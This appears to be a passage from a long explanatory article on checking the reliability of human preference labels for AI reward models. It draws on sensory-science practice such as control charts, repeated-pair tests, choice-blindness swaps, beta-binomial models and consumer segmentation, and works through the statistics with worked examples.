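With p = 0.85 and n = 40, the standard error is 0.056 and the limit is 0.85 − 0.17 = 0.68. A week breaches the limit if 27 or fewer of the 40 annotators choose A. If nothing has changed, this will happen only about once in 230 weeks, so the developer should take a breach seriously.

The chart is much worse at detecting small changes. The table shows how often the chart would give a warning if the true rate fell and stayed down, including over six weeks, the length of the labelling contract in Nathan Lambert's example.

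| True share choosing A | Chance of a breach in one week | Chance of a breach within six weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% (no change) | 0.4% | 3% |
| 80% | 4% | 23% |
| 75% | 18% | 69% |
| 70% | 42% | 96% |

A fall from 85% to 80%, which would happen if one annotator in seven began clicking at random, would probably go unnoticed for the whole contract. The developer would need about 1,000 judgements, or 25 weeks' worth, to have a 90% chance of detecting it with a three-sigma limit.

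Combining weeks makes smaller declines detectable. Over four weeks there are 160 judgements, and the limit rises to 76.5%. Weekly counts of 31, 30, 31 and 30 would each pass, but their total of 122 is just below the four-week limit. A large project can also collect more checks. A project that collected 10,000 labels a week and used the olive oil panels' 9% rate of checks would have 900 checks a week. If they all came from pairs with an expected rate of 85%, the weekly limit would be 81.4%, and the chart would catch a fall to 80% in most weeks.

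The checks have to use several pairs, because an annotator who sees the same pair every week will soon recognise it. They also have to come from many people. If only a few annotators supply the 40 judgements, one person's habits can move the total a lot, and false alarms will be more common than the formula predicts. The 85% also has to be estimated from enough earlier judgements. If it came from 200, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and at 80% the chart would give false alarms ten times as often.

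A breach means that something has probably changed, but it could have several causes. The annotators may be careless or tired, the supplier may have brought in new people, or someone may have altered the guidelines or the form. A response may also have become wrong, for example because it names a prime minister who has since left office. The developer can narrow down the cause with reference pairs that differ in different ways. If annotators are clicking at random, the votes on every lopsided pair will move towards an even split. If they have become stricter about length, the votes will shift on pairs in which one response is much longer, but not on the others.

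Some reference pairs should be close calls, because a pair that normally splits evenly is more sensitive to a change in taste. Its chart can also signal a shift in either direction, whereas the chart for the 85% pair can never signal a rise because its upper limit is above 100%. However, an evenly split pair can't reveal random clicking, which also produces an even split.

When the guidelines change, the old expected rates no longer apply. The developer should measure the reference pairs again and store the guideline version with every label. Otherwise the reward model will learn from a mixture of two standards, and nobody will be able to separate the labels later.

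### What happens within a labelling session

Most of the evidence on tired annotators comes from tasks other than choosing between two responses. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, had 908 people each label a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The last tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but they had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so the annotators may have become more lenient without becoming less accurate.

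The trend may also be weaker than it looks. Beck and colleagues put the tweets in random order, but each tweet kept the same position for all of the roughly 15 people who labelled it. If a few especially offensive tweets came early by chance, all of their labels would add to the apparent trend. The published standard errors are the size expected if all 44,550 labels were independent. If differences between tweets accounted for 30% of the variation in labels, the correct standard errors would be more than twice as large, and the trend would still be statistically significant for offensive language but not for hate speech. Even by the published figures, the trend was significant in only five of the ten combinations of label and form layout.

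Accuracy is easier to track when the task has right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reanalyses a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each labelled 200 small pictures of things such as cats and lorries. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Only 18 people lost more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, but that is more than chance would explain, since it would have produced just one or two such cases if everyone had worked steadily at the average accuracy.

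Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't looking. One of the nine answered nine of the ten checks correctly, but their accuracy briefly fell to about 15% halfway through the session before recovering. A developer who used only a pass mark for the whole session would keep all of that person's labels. Checking accuracy in separate blocks of each session would expose a lapse like this, provided every block had enough items with known answers.

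Reading a scan resembles expert labelling more than naming a cat does. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists interpreting mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. They also cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts differed more from the final, checked versions as the day went on, with a partial recovery around midday. The recovery suggests that a proper break helps, although the cases that arrive at different times of day may also differ.

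*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes an experiment with side-by-side preference labels. It reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour among annotators who simply chose a response, by 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 among those who used the paper's proposed method. Each group had only five people, so a single tired annotator could account for much of the difference. The experiment is weak evidence for choosing one labeling method over another or for setting a maximum number of hours.

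### What happens over weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches of about 500. The students' agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in the batch that coincided with university tests and assignment deadlines.

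The students also got faster, from about 20 seconds a tweet during training to under 9. This probably doesn't explain the fall in agreement, because most of the speeding up happened early, while agreement was still high, and they labelled the tweets they disagreed about no faster than the others. Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to reject someone's labels.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. But three people working separately would seldom reach the same tweet in the same minute, and these students did so 901 times. They may have been sitting together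 and talking, even though the software hid their labels from one another. If so, some of the early agreement was not independent, and the later decline partly reflects the students starting to judge alone.

Runs of identical labels got longer too, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues read as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But run length also depends on how often people use each label. The final dataset's mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets would give an average run of about 1.6 in random order. An annotator who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85 without any loss of attention.

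This check works better for preference labels because a developer can assign responses to the left and right at random. An annotator with no position bias should then pick the same side in runs that average two labels, whatever the quality of the responses. In 200 labels, about one careful annotator in six will by chance pick the same side ten or more times in a row, so a single streak doesn't prove carelessness.

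Taste can drift even when people stay attentive. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026), two researchers read 1,000 sentences from scientific papers, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked each use of "rather than" that annoyed them. In sentences from 2026, one annotator found 5.6% of uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change happened between sessions, and shorter sessions would not have prevented it. The annotators had analysed the first batch before starting the second, which may have primed them. The difference is barely statistically significant, but the other annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase.

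This is a particular risk in preference labelling. Annotators who read hundreds of chatbot answers may come to hate an opening compliment that most users barely notice, or stop noticing a habit that irritates users. Their labels would then reflect the tastes of professional annotators rather than those of users. The three-month wait between consumer tests of the same product limits this kind of change.

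*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether such changes in annotators could systematically distort labels and, through them, the reward model. The danger is greatest when annotators change together. If everyone has grown tired of the same phrase by the fourth week, adding more annotators that week won't help. The developer can spread each type of prompt and each model's responses across all the weeks, so that changing standards don't favour whichever model came last.

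All of this requires a record of when each label was made. Abdulmumin and colleagues published the time of every label, so outsiders can question their explanation. A developer that buys labels should ask the supplier for these times, a code for each annotator, the start and end of each session, and the date of every change to the guidelines. The average HelpSteer3-Preference annotator made too few judgements to drift much during that project, but a few may have made far more.

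## Checking whether judges repeat their choices

A panel's average can hold steady for weeks while individual members contradict themselves from one day to the next. Control charts won't show this if the contradictions cancel out. Companies check for it with repeats, giving a member the same samples again without saying so.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges each year for four years at a California competition. Each panel of four received a flight of 30 wines that, unknown to the judges, included sets of three glasses from the same bottle.

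Only about 10% of the judges consistently scored glasses of the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one glass a bronze score and another a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, perhaps because a fault such as a vinegary smell is easier to recognise than excellence.

Medal groups can exaggerate a judge's inconsistency, because a single point can separate silver from gold. In a follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, and suggested that an expert should reach 0.7. In both his study and another by Richard Gawel and Peter Godden, fewer than 30% of the judges did so.

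A UC Davis summary of research on wine experts sounds more favourable, with two thirds of judges showing statistically significant reliability. But a judge could easily meet that standard and still fail Hodgson's test, because even a fairly weak correlation can be significant. If a judge scored 30 wines twice, a correlation of about 0.36 between the two sets of scores would be significant, although the first set would explain only 13% of the variation in the second.

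The tasting conditions may explain some of the judges' inconsistency. Thirty wines is several times the textbook's limit for beer, and carry-over from one wine to the next may also have affected the scores. The cause hardly matters to a producer, since the same wine can't deserve both bronze and gold. Consumers, however, can change their preferences without being wrong.

### Repeated pairs in consumer tests

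*Consumer Testing*, a guide in the Journal of the Society of Cosmetic Chemists, describes a repeated-pair test that G. E. Ferris published in 1958. Each person compares the same two samples twice, with new code numbers the second time so they don't recognise the pair. According to the guide, the analyst can then estimate how many people really perceive a difference and base their choice on it, and this group is usually fairly small.

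Mark Moody, a market researcher, gives an example with two oatmeals. Among 250 people, about 137 prefer A and 113 prefer B. When they compare the same pair again, 40 people switch from A to B and 40 from B to A. That leaves 97 who choose A both times and 73 who choose B both times.

Moody assumes that the 80 people who switched couldn't tell the oatmeals apart. About as many others would have given the same answer twice by chance, so he estimates that 160 of the 250 people couldn't tell. Removing the 80 who repeated their answer by chance leaves 57 votes for A and 33 for B, so 63% of the people who can taste the difference prefer A.

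He admits that this may overestimate the number who can't tell the oatmeals apart. If the oatmeals look different, someone with no strong feelings who picked A the first time may pick B the second time to be fair. People may also switch because they like both samples equally, even if they can easily tell them apart. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper from the Marketing Science Institute, compares a format of four paired comparisons with one that combines two triangle tests and a single paired comparison. The triangle tests could help identify people who can tell the samples apart but like them equally.

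### Whether to drop people who switch

Moody recommends leaving out people who switched when testing whether A has won. A leads by 24 votes with or without them, but that lead is stronger evidence among 170 people than among 250. Leaving them out raises the test statistic from 1.52 to 1.84 and lowers the p-value from 0.13 to 0.07. In a database of 119 repeated-pair tests, Moody found 13 significant differences that a simpler analysis would have missed.

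However, the improvement comes from asking everyone twice, not from dropping the people who switched. Suppose the analyst keeps all 250 people and averages each person's two answers, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Everyone who switched then scores zero, and the test statistic is again 1.84. Moody estimates that the company could get the same sensitivity by asking about 375 people once. Repeating the test therefore saves money only if recruiting 125 more people costs more than serving 250 people again.

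Dropping people who switch their choice changes the size of the reported preference. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of picking A in each of two independent tastings. Then 36% of people will pick A twice, 16% will pick B twice and 48% will switch. Among those who repeat their choice, 69% (36 out of every 52) pick A. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the filtered labels would learn a score gap of 0.81 instead of 0.41. The gap always doubles under these assumptions, because filtering squares the odds.

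Wilke, Cochrane and Chambers (2006), in *Multiple preference tests can provide more information on consumer preferences*, also favour keeping everyone's answers. They gave consumers the same pair four times, and many people switched at least once. All four tests led to the same basic conclusion, but the percentage who preferred a product sometimes varied, and the first test didn't always show how strong the preference was. They warn that leaving out inconsistent answers distorts the pattern. Lam and colleagues also saw people change their minds between test designs, yet the sweeter drink and the saltier crisps came out ahead in all three designs.

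If all 250 people in Moody's example had the same 55% chance of picking A each time, about 124 would have switched. Only 80 did, so some people must have had firmer preferences than others. An analyst who keeps everyone in the data can use this difference to look for groups with opposite tastes.

### Repeated choices between AI responses

Developers rarely publish repeat tests of preference labels, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small one. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, but it had notes about the participant's life and preferences for only one of them. Participants said whether one answer was much better, slightly better, or about the same as the other. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

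| First judgement | Pairs repeated | Preferred the same answer again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

An agreement rate of 68% doesn't mean that 68% of the labels reflect what people usually prefer. Suppose that a person has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability q, independently each time. The two answers agree if the person makes the usual choice twice or departs from it twice:

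agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.8, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. To work backwards from an observed rate, the analyst can use

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

By this estimate, about one label in five goes against the person's own usual choice. The same formula gives a q of 0.85 for "much better" and 0.71 for "slightly better".

| Chance of making the usual choice (q) | Agreement between two answers |
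| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% |

The estimate of 0.8 assumes that every pair is equally difficult. The same 68% would result if people always made the same choice on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, but the average chance of making the usual choice would then be 0.68. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs gives an average between 0.68 and 0.8, so one in five is the lowest estimate of the share of labels that differ from the usual choice.

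Ties could push the estimate the other way. Participants could answer "about the same" the second time, and the published rate counts that as a failure to repeat the choice. In the study's main dataset, 18% of judgements were ties. If ties were about as common in the repeats, about 14 of the 24 failures would be ties and the other 10 would be reversals. Among pairs with a clear preference both times, agreement would then be 84%, and q would be about 0.9.

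The formula also assumes that a judge's second answer doesn't depend on the first. A judge who remembers an earlier choice may repeat it to be consistent, which makes their preferences look firmer than they are. Judges may also change their minds for a good reason if they have learned more about the subject in the meantime.

The sample is also small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which corresponds to a q between 0.69 and 0.87. The uncertainty is greater still because the comparisons came from only ten people, and those who returned may have been unusually conscientious. The difference between "much better" and "slightly better" is plausible, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

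Judges' inconsistency also limits how accurate a reward model can be. The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of preferences in a test using only "much better" pairs. If people make their usual choice 85% of the time on such pairs, a model that always predicted the usual choice would match only about 85% of the labels. An auditor should compare the reward model's accuracy with that limit rather than with 100%.

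### Using repeats to check individual annotators

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiding duplicate pairs among each annotator's tasks. The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and measure how often the annotator agrees. But the expert may have different tastes, and agreement on close calls is weak evidence that the annotator was careful. For three of the paper's four datasets, even an ideal expert check would need about 100 to 500 pairs to judge one annotator reasonably well.

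Repeated pairs compare each annotator's choices with their own earlier ones, so differences in taste between annotators don't affect the result. Suppose careful annotators repeat 90% of their choices. An annotator who is just as consistent when paying attention, but clicks at random on one pair in five, will repeat about 76%. To tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other, the developer needs about 70 repeats from each. The average HelpSteer3-Preference annotator made fewer judgements than that in total, so a similar project could measure the consistency of the group but not of most individuals.

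The developer also has to compare annotators on similar pairs, because a careful person who gets mostly close pairs will reverse their choices more often than a careless person who gets mostly easy ones. The model Liu and colleagues use, however, gives every attentive annotator the same chance of contradicting themselves on every pair.

Text is easier to recognise than a coded cup, so annotators shouldn't see a repeated pair soon after the original. A developer can check for memory effects by varying the delay before the repeat. If annotators repeat 90% of their choices after an hour but only 70% after a week, some of the early agreement probably came from memory.

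The responses should also swap sides on the repeat. Otherwise, someone who always clicks the left response will look perfectly consistent. Even with the swap, an annotator who always picks the longer response will pass. Liu and colleagues propose linking pay to the results of such checks, but this could encourage annotators to adopt rules like that one, which are quick to apply and easy to repeat.

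### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Some existing datasets contain accidental repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for them in PRISM, where people from many countries rate chatbots' responses in their own conversations, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rate how harmful various prompts are. Both datasets use 100-point scales, and Ghafouri and colleagues called a person's ratings of two similar items inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of the similar pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% in PluriHarms.

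Neither figure directly measures how often judges repeat their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs, which is compatible with an overall rate of 20% only if the more consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, and more than half of the comparisons involved prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered different in harmfulness. A 15-point gap between the ratings of those prompts could be correct.

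The effect of wording is clearer in the prompts they considered equivalent, where 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed PRISM's inconsistent pairs to 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference but gave a rating anyway. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced one time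 and evasive the next. Four more seemed to be errors in doing the task, and one a real but unsettled opinion.

The 57% figure can't be applied to PRISM ratings as a whole, because the 44 cases include only ratings that differed by at least 15 points. For the same reason, they can't show how often people contradict themselves. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they could think of no reason to prefer one such reply to another. But PRISM conversations begin with responses from several models, so a greeting might get a lower score when a warmer one appears beside it.

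### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering for consistency made the panel stricter, because the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

It isn't clear that the stricter panel is better. Someone whose ratings all fall between 90 and 100 never contradicts themselves, because their ratings can't differ by 15 points. Strict annotators would therefore look consistent even if they didn't distinguish between prompts, like the assessor who gives every jam a 5. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so a developer should compare any filter with random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering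 improves a reward model.

They also respond to several objections, including that inconsistency is just noise, which better statistical models can handle or large samples can average out. They reply that inconsistency skews harm ratings downwards, and that a missing preference needs different treatment from a weak one. The second point is less convincing for paired choices, because the votes of people with no preference cancel out unless something irrelevant, such as length, decides them.

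Another objection is that the annotators were inconsistent because they weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. But passing a few checks doesn't rule out lapses, as the picture-labelling data showed.

On cost, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small set of items would be enough to give useful information. They accept that human preferences may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, but argue that safety and personalisation will still depend on human judgement. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets.

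Repeats can't detect an ambiguous question, because annotators who interpret "helpful" differently may each repeat their choices reliably.

### Swapping people's choices

Researchers can ask judges to repeat a comparison. They can also deceive judges by giving them the option they rejected, telling them it is the one they chose, and asking them to explain why they liked it.

Hall and colleagues ran a jam and tea experiment with 180 shoppers at a supermarket in Lund, Sweden. They filled double-ended jars with a different jam or tea at each end and secretly turned them over between tastings. Shoppers tried two samples and picked their favourite. They then tried what they thought was their favourite again and explained their choice.

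Only about 14% of shoppers objected when they tasted or smelled the wrong product. Around 7% said afterwards that they had noticed something, and 12% remarked that the sample seemed stronger, sweeter or otherwise different without realising it was the wrong one. Together, these responses covered about a third of the swaps. Even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped with bitter grapefruit, no more than a fifth of shoppers objected at the time.

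The shoppers may have missed the swaps because they couldn't tell the samples apart, although they rated them easy to distinguish (7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea). A triangle test with the same shoppers would have been stronger evidence that they could tell them apart, because people often overestimate their ability to do this. Hall and colleagues also doubt that shoppers stayed silent out of politeness, because they had another chance to speak up after learning about the trick, and many seemed surprised. Shoppers with more at stake, who would take their chosen product home, noticed no more jam swaps than the others, and fewer tea swaps.

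*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the test to preference labels. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Annotators failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

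In one case, an annotator chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The annotator praised that response as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim.

The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps escaped notice. Wu counted a detection only if the written justification explicitly said that the response shown wasn't the one chosen, so the count missed anyone who suspected a website fault and carried on. Some awareness of the swaps was shown by 40% of participants, including nine who described the trick in a final questionnaire but had not reported a single swap. The 9% of swaps detected is therefore most comparable to the 14% of supermarket shoppers who objected at once, not the third who noticed in any way.

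### What this means for written justifications

Written justifications are a poor safeguard against misrecorded labels, though developers sometimes treat a sensible one as evidence that the annotator chose carefully. Someone who clicks the wrong button could defend the mistake as fluently as a deliberate choice. Wu found that justifications for unreported swaps were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as much time to write. A reviewer who read only the explanation of the Lucifer response would have had no reason to suspect that the annotator had chosen the other response.

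The form's layout may make this worse. Wu's annotators could see only one response while they wrote, and had no A or B label to remind them of their choice. A form that keeps both responses on screen and highlights the chosen one should make a mistake easier to spot. The developer should also make sure the form never displays the wrong choice. Wu cites earlier research in which people who accepted a swapped choice between two faces carried the new preference into later choices, so a display error could affect more than one label.

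None of this shows that the original choices were random. To notice a swap, people have to remember what they chose, compare it with what is in front of them and trust their memory over the form. Someone could choose the same jam nine times out of ten and still miss a swap in a busy supermarket. Some of Wu's annotators who reported nothing wrote justifications that matched the response they had originally chosen, not the one on the screen, so they evidently remembered something about their reasons.

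Neither experiment asked people to judge the same pair twice, so neither can be used to estimate q. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but that measures the damage from wrong labels, not how often annotators produce them. To learn how stable its labels are, a developer has to have annotators judge some pairs more than once.

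## Telling real disagreement from noise

Repeats also help to explain a close result. Suppose response A wins 58% of the votes against response B. Every annotator may slightly prefer A and pick it 58% of the time. Or 60% of annotators may strongly prefer A and pick it 90% of the time, while the other 40% pick B 90% of the time. A then also gets 58% of the votes (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58).

| | Everyone slightly prefers A | People split 60/40 |
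| --- | --- | --- |
| A's share of the votes | 58% | 58% |
| Two different people agree | 51% | 51% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 51% | 82% |

If about 25 people judge the pair twice, the developer can usually tell which of these two populations it has, provided they don't remember their earlier answers. Recruiting more annotators or measuring how often annotators agree with one another won't separate the two.

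A Bradley–Terry reward model learns the same score gap, 0.32, from a population where everyone slightly prefers A and from one split between strong preferences. That gap is accurate for the first population but wrong for every person in the second, where the true gap is 2.2 in favor of A for most people and 2.2 against A for the rest.

### The beta-binomial model

Food companies sometimes have each person repeat a test several times to get more answers from fewer people. The standard binomial test assumes that every answer has the same chance of being A. Bi, Templeton-Janik and colleagues (2000) point out that this is often untrue, and replace the binomial with the beta-binomial model. Bi and Ennis (1999), in *The power of sensory discrimination methods*, trace the beta-binomial model's use for repeated taste tests to papers they published from 1998.

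In this model each person has their own probability of choosing A, and these probabilities follow a flexible curve called a beta distribution. The curve has an average, μ, and a parameter γ (gamma) for how much people differ:

variance between people = γ × μ(1 − μ)

γ ranges from 0, when everyone has the same probability, to 1, when everyone always repeats their choice. The split population above has a γ of 0.63. In Moody's oatmeal test, where 80 of 250 people switched, γ is about 0.35.

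Ignoring γ makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose 50 people from the split population each judge the pair four times, and A gets 116 of the 200 votes. A binomial test gives a p-value of 0.02. But four answers from one person carry less information than four answers from different people, so the analyst has to divide the 200 by 1 + 3γ. This makes them equivalent to only 69 independent answers, and the p-value rises to 0.18.

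The beta-binomial isn't needed when each person answers once. *Biofortified Cassava with Pro-Vitamin A Is Sensory and Culturally Acceptable*, a study of food for Kenyan schoolchildren, used it for a repeated difference test but used ordinary binomial tables for a preference test with one answer per person. Most preference labels are also single answers, which give a sound total but no information about γ.

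A high γ doesn't prove that a population contains opposed groups. If votes split evenly, a γ of 0.2 could mean that 10% of people always choose A, 10% always choose B and everyone else chooses at random with equal odds. It could also mean that half the people choose A 72% of the time and the other half choose it 28% of the time. Two answers per person aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

In difference tests, γ can also come from differences in judges' skill. *Sensory difference tests overdispersion and warm up* found a significant γ when it pooled more and less sensitive judges. In a further experiment, a warm-up improved the less sensitive judges' performance, and pooling them with the others no longer produced a significant γ.

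### Looking for segments among coffee drinkers

To find segments, or groups of consumers with different preferences, food companies usually have each consumer score many products. The analyst subtracts each person's average score, so that generous scorers don't form a separate group, then uses clustering software to group people with similar patterns of likes and dislikes. Clustering normally puts each person in exactly one group, while latent class models estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. In the split population, someone who picks A three times out of four has a 99% chance of being in the group that prefers A. Someone who picks each response twice has a 60% chance, the same as before they answered.

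At the University of California, Davis, 118 people who drink black coffee each tasted 27 brews made from the same beans, which differed only in strength, extraction and brewing temperature. In *Consumer preferences for black coffee are spread over a wide range*, Cotter, Batali and colleagues report that the tasters fell into two segments. One liked more intense coffee, with more acidity and roasted flavour. The other liked subtler coffee and disliked high acidity and bitterness, so a brew that pleased one segment could put off the other.

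It is easier to believe that coffee drinkers' tastes differ than that they fall into these exact segments. Cotter (2020) reported three segments rather than two in an earlier talk about the experiment, *Investigating Consumer Preferences for Black Coffee*. Gunning, Serantes Laforgue and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same ratings in *AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data*. They calculated how strongly each drinker's liking rose or fell with each flavour that drinker reported, and grouped people by the results. They also found two segments, one of 57 people who leaned towards roasted and chocolate flavours and one of 61 who leaned towards fruity and floral ones.

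These sound much like the segments in the original study, but they contain different people. Gunning and colleagues report an overlap of only about 25% between the two "roasted" segments and 34% between the two "fruity" ones. Dividing 118 people in half at random, twice, would produce about as much overlap. The expected figure would be 25% of everyone, 33% of the people in at least one of the two groups, or 50% of one group, depending on how overlap is measured. A company could reasonably conclude from the coffee data that some people like stronger coffee than others, but it shouldn't use either analysis to decide which coffee to send to a particular customer.

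### How noise can produce segments

Clustering software will divide people into groups even if they all have the same taste. Suppose 200 annotators each judge 20 pairs of responses, one warm and one brisk, and choose by tossing a coin. An analyst then puts the 100 people who chose the most warm responses in one group and the rest in another. The "warm" group will have chosen the warm response about 59% of the time and the "brisk" group about 41%. This difference would be highly significant in an ordinary test, because the analyst formed the groups using the same choices being tested.

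The coffee analyses have a similar problem, because most of the differences between groups were in the data used to form those groups. Cotter and colleagues grouped people by which brews they liked, and their groups differed significantly on ten brews but only five flavours. Gunning and colleagues grouped people by flavour, and theirs differed on twelve flavours but only two brews.

A better test is to compare the groups on new choices. If the 200 coin-tossers judged another 20 pairs, both groups would choose the warm response about half the time, whereas real segments would still differ. An analyst with no budget for a second round can form the groups from half of each person's choices and compare them on the other half. The analyst should also check whether the same people are still grouped together when the method or the number of groups changes. Published consumer studies often skip these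 checks.

Another useful test is whether modeling each group separately improves prediction. Gunning and colleagues trained separate models to predict liking scores for each segment of coffee drinkers. These explained 38% and 54% of the variation, compared with 47% for a single model of everyone, so on average, knowing a drinker's segment added almost nothing.

### When to make two products

If segments are real, the product with the best average score may be a poor choice. Suppose half of a company's customers rate a light roast 8 out of 9 and a dark roast 4, and the other half do the reverse. Both coffees average 6, as does a medium roast that everyone rates 6, so the company can't use averages to choose among the three. But if it sells both the light and the dark roast, every customer can have a coffee they rate 8.

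New Food's *Identifying consumer preference segments in NPD* describes a test in which consumers as a whole showed no significant preference among five prototypes, even though the prototypes differed in many sensory attributes. It also reports that segmentation gave L'Oréal the opportunity to introduce a new product. The article promotes the method it describes, so it is better evidence that companies use segments this way than that the resulting products succeed.

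A second product adds costs, such as another production line and more shelf space. A second chatbot style is cheaper to offer, since one model can write warmly for one person and briskly for another. In the split population, giving everyone A matches what people would choose 58% of the time, while giving each group its favourite would match 90%. If everyone only slightly prefers A, offering both gains nothing. When a question has a correct answer, such as the dose of a medicine, every group needs that answer, even if some prefer a wrong one.

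### How a panel can be reliable when its members disagree

An average rating can be very stable even if the people who gave the ratings hardly agree. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) is a test for AI models built from consumer ratings of 215 plant-based foods, with at least 100 ratings for each product. It uses untrained panelists' ratings of how similar each product was to the meat or dairy food it imitates, not how much they liked it.

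Across 627 panelists, agreement was barely above chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.077. Two panelists put a pair of products in the same order 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the split-half reliability of the panel's average ranking, which measures how well two halves of a panel reproduce each other's results, was 0.825.

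Both figures can be right because individual quirks cancel out in an average, while differences between the products remain. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one panelist, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n panelists:

reliability = n × alpha / (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

| Ratings per product | Predicted reliability of the average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 |
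| 3 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.89 |

The formula predicts 0.81 for 50 ratings, half of the 100, which is close to the measured 0.825. A project that collected only three ratings per product from people who agreed this little would learn almost nothing about any single product.

Disagreement can be real even when the average is reliable. In the split population, 40% of people strongly prefer B, yet two large random halves would both give A about 58% of the votes. A low alpha doesn't show that panelists were careless either, because alpha also depends on the products they compare. Ten brands of plant-based nuggets may be hard to rank, and adding real chicken to the test would probably raise alpha even with the same panelists.

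*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher split-half reliabilities for AI responses, of 0.975 and 0.966. Its annotators compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. But the study split the data by conversation, not by annotator, and compared scores for just four advertisement positions, each based on hundreds of judgements. The result shows that the average preference for each position holds across conversations, but not how much annotators agree on any one answer.

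### What a kappa of 0.89 means after filtering

Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement from HelpSteer3-Preference. They kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The weighted kappa of 0.89 measures agreement only among the scores that remained.

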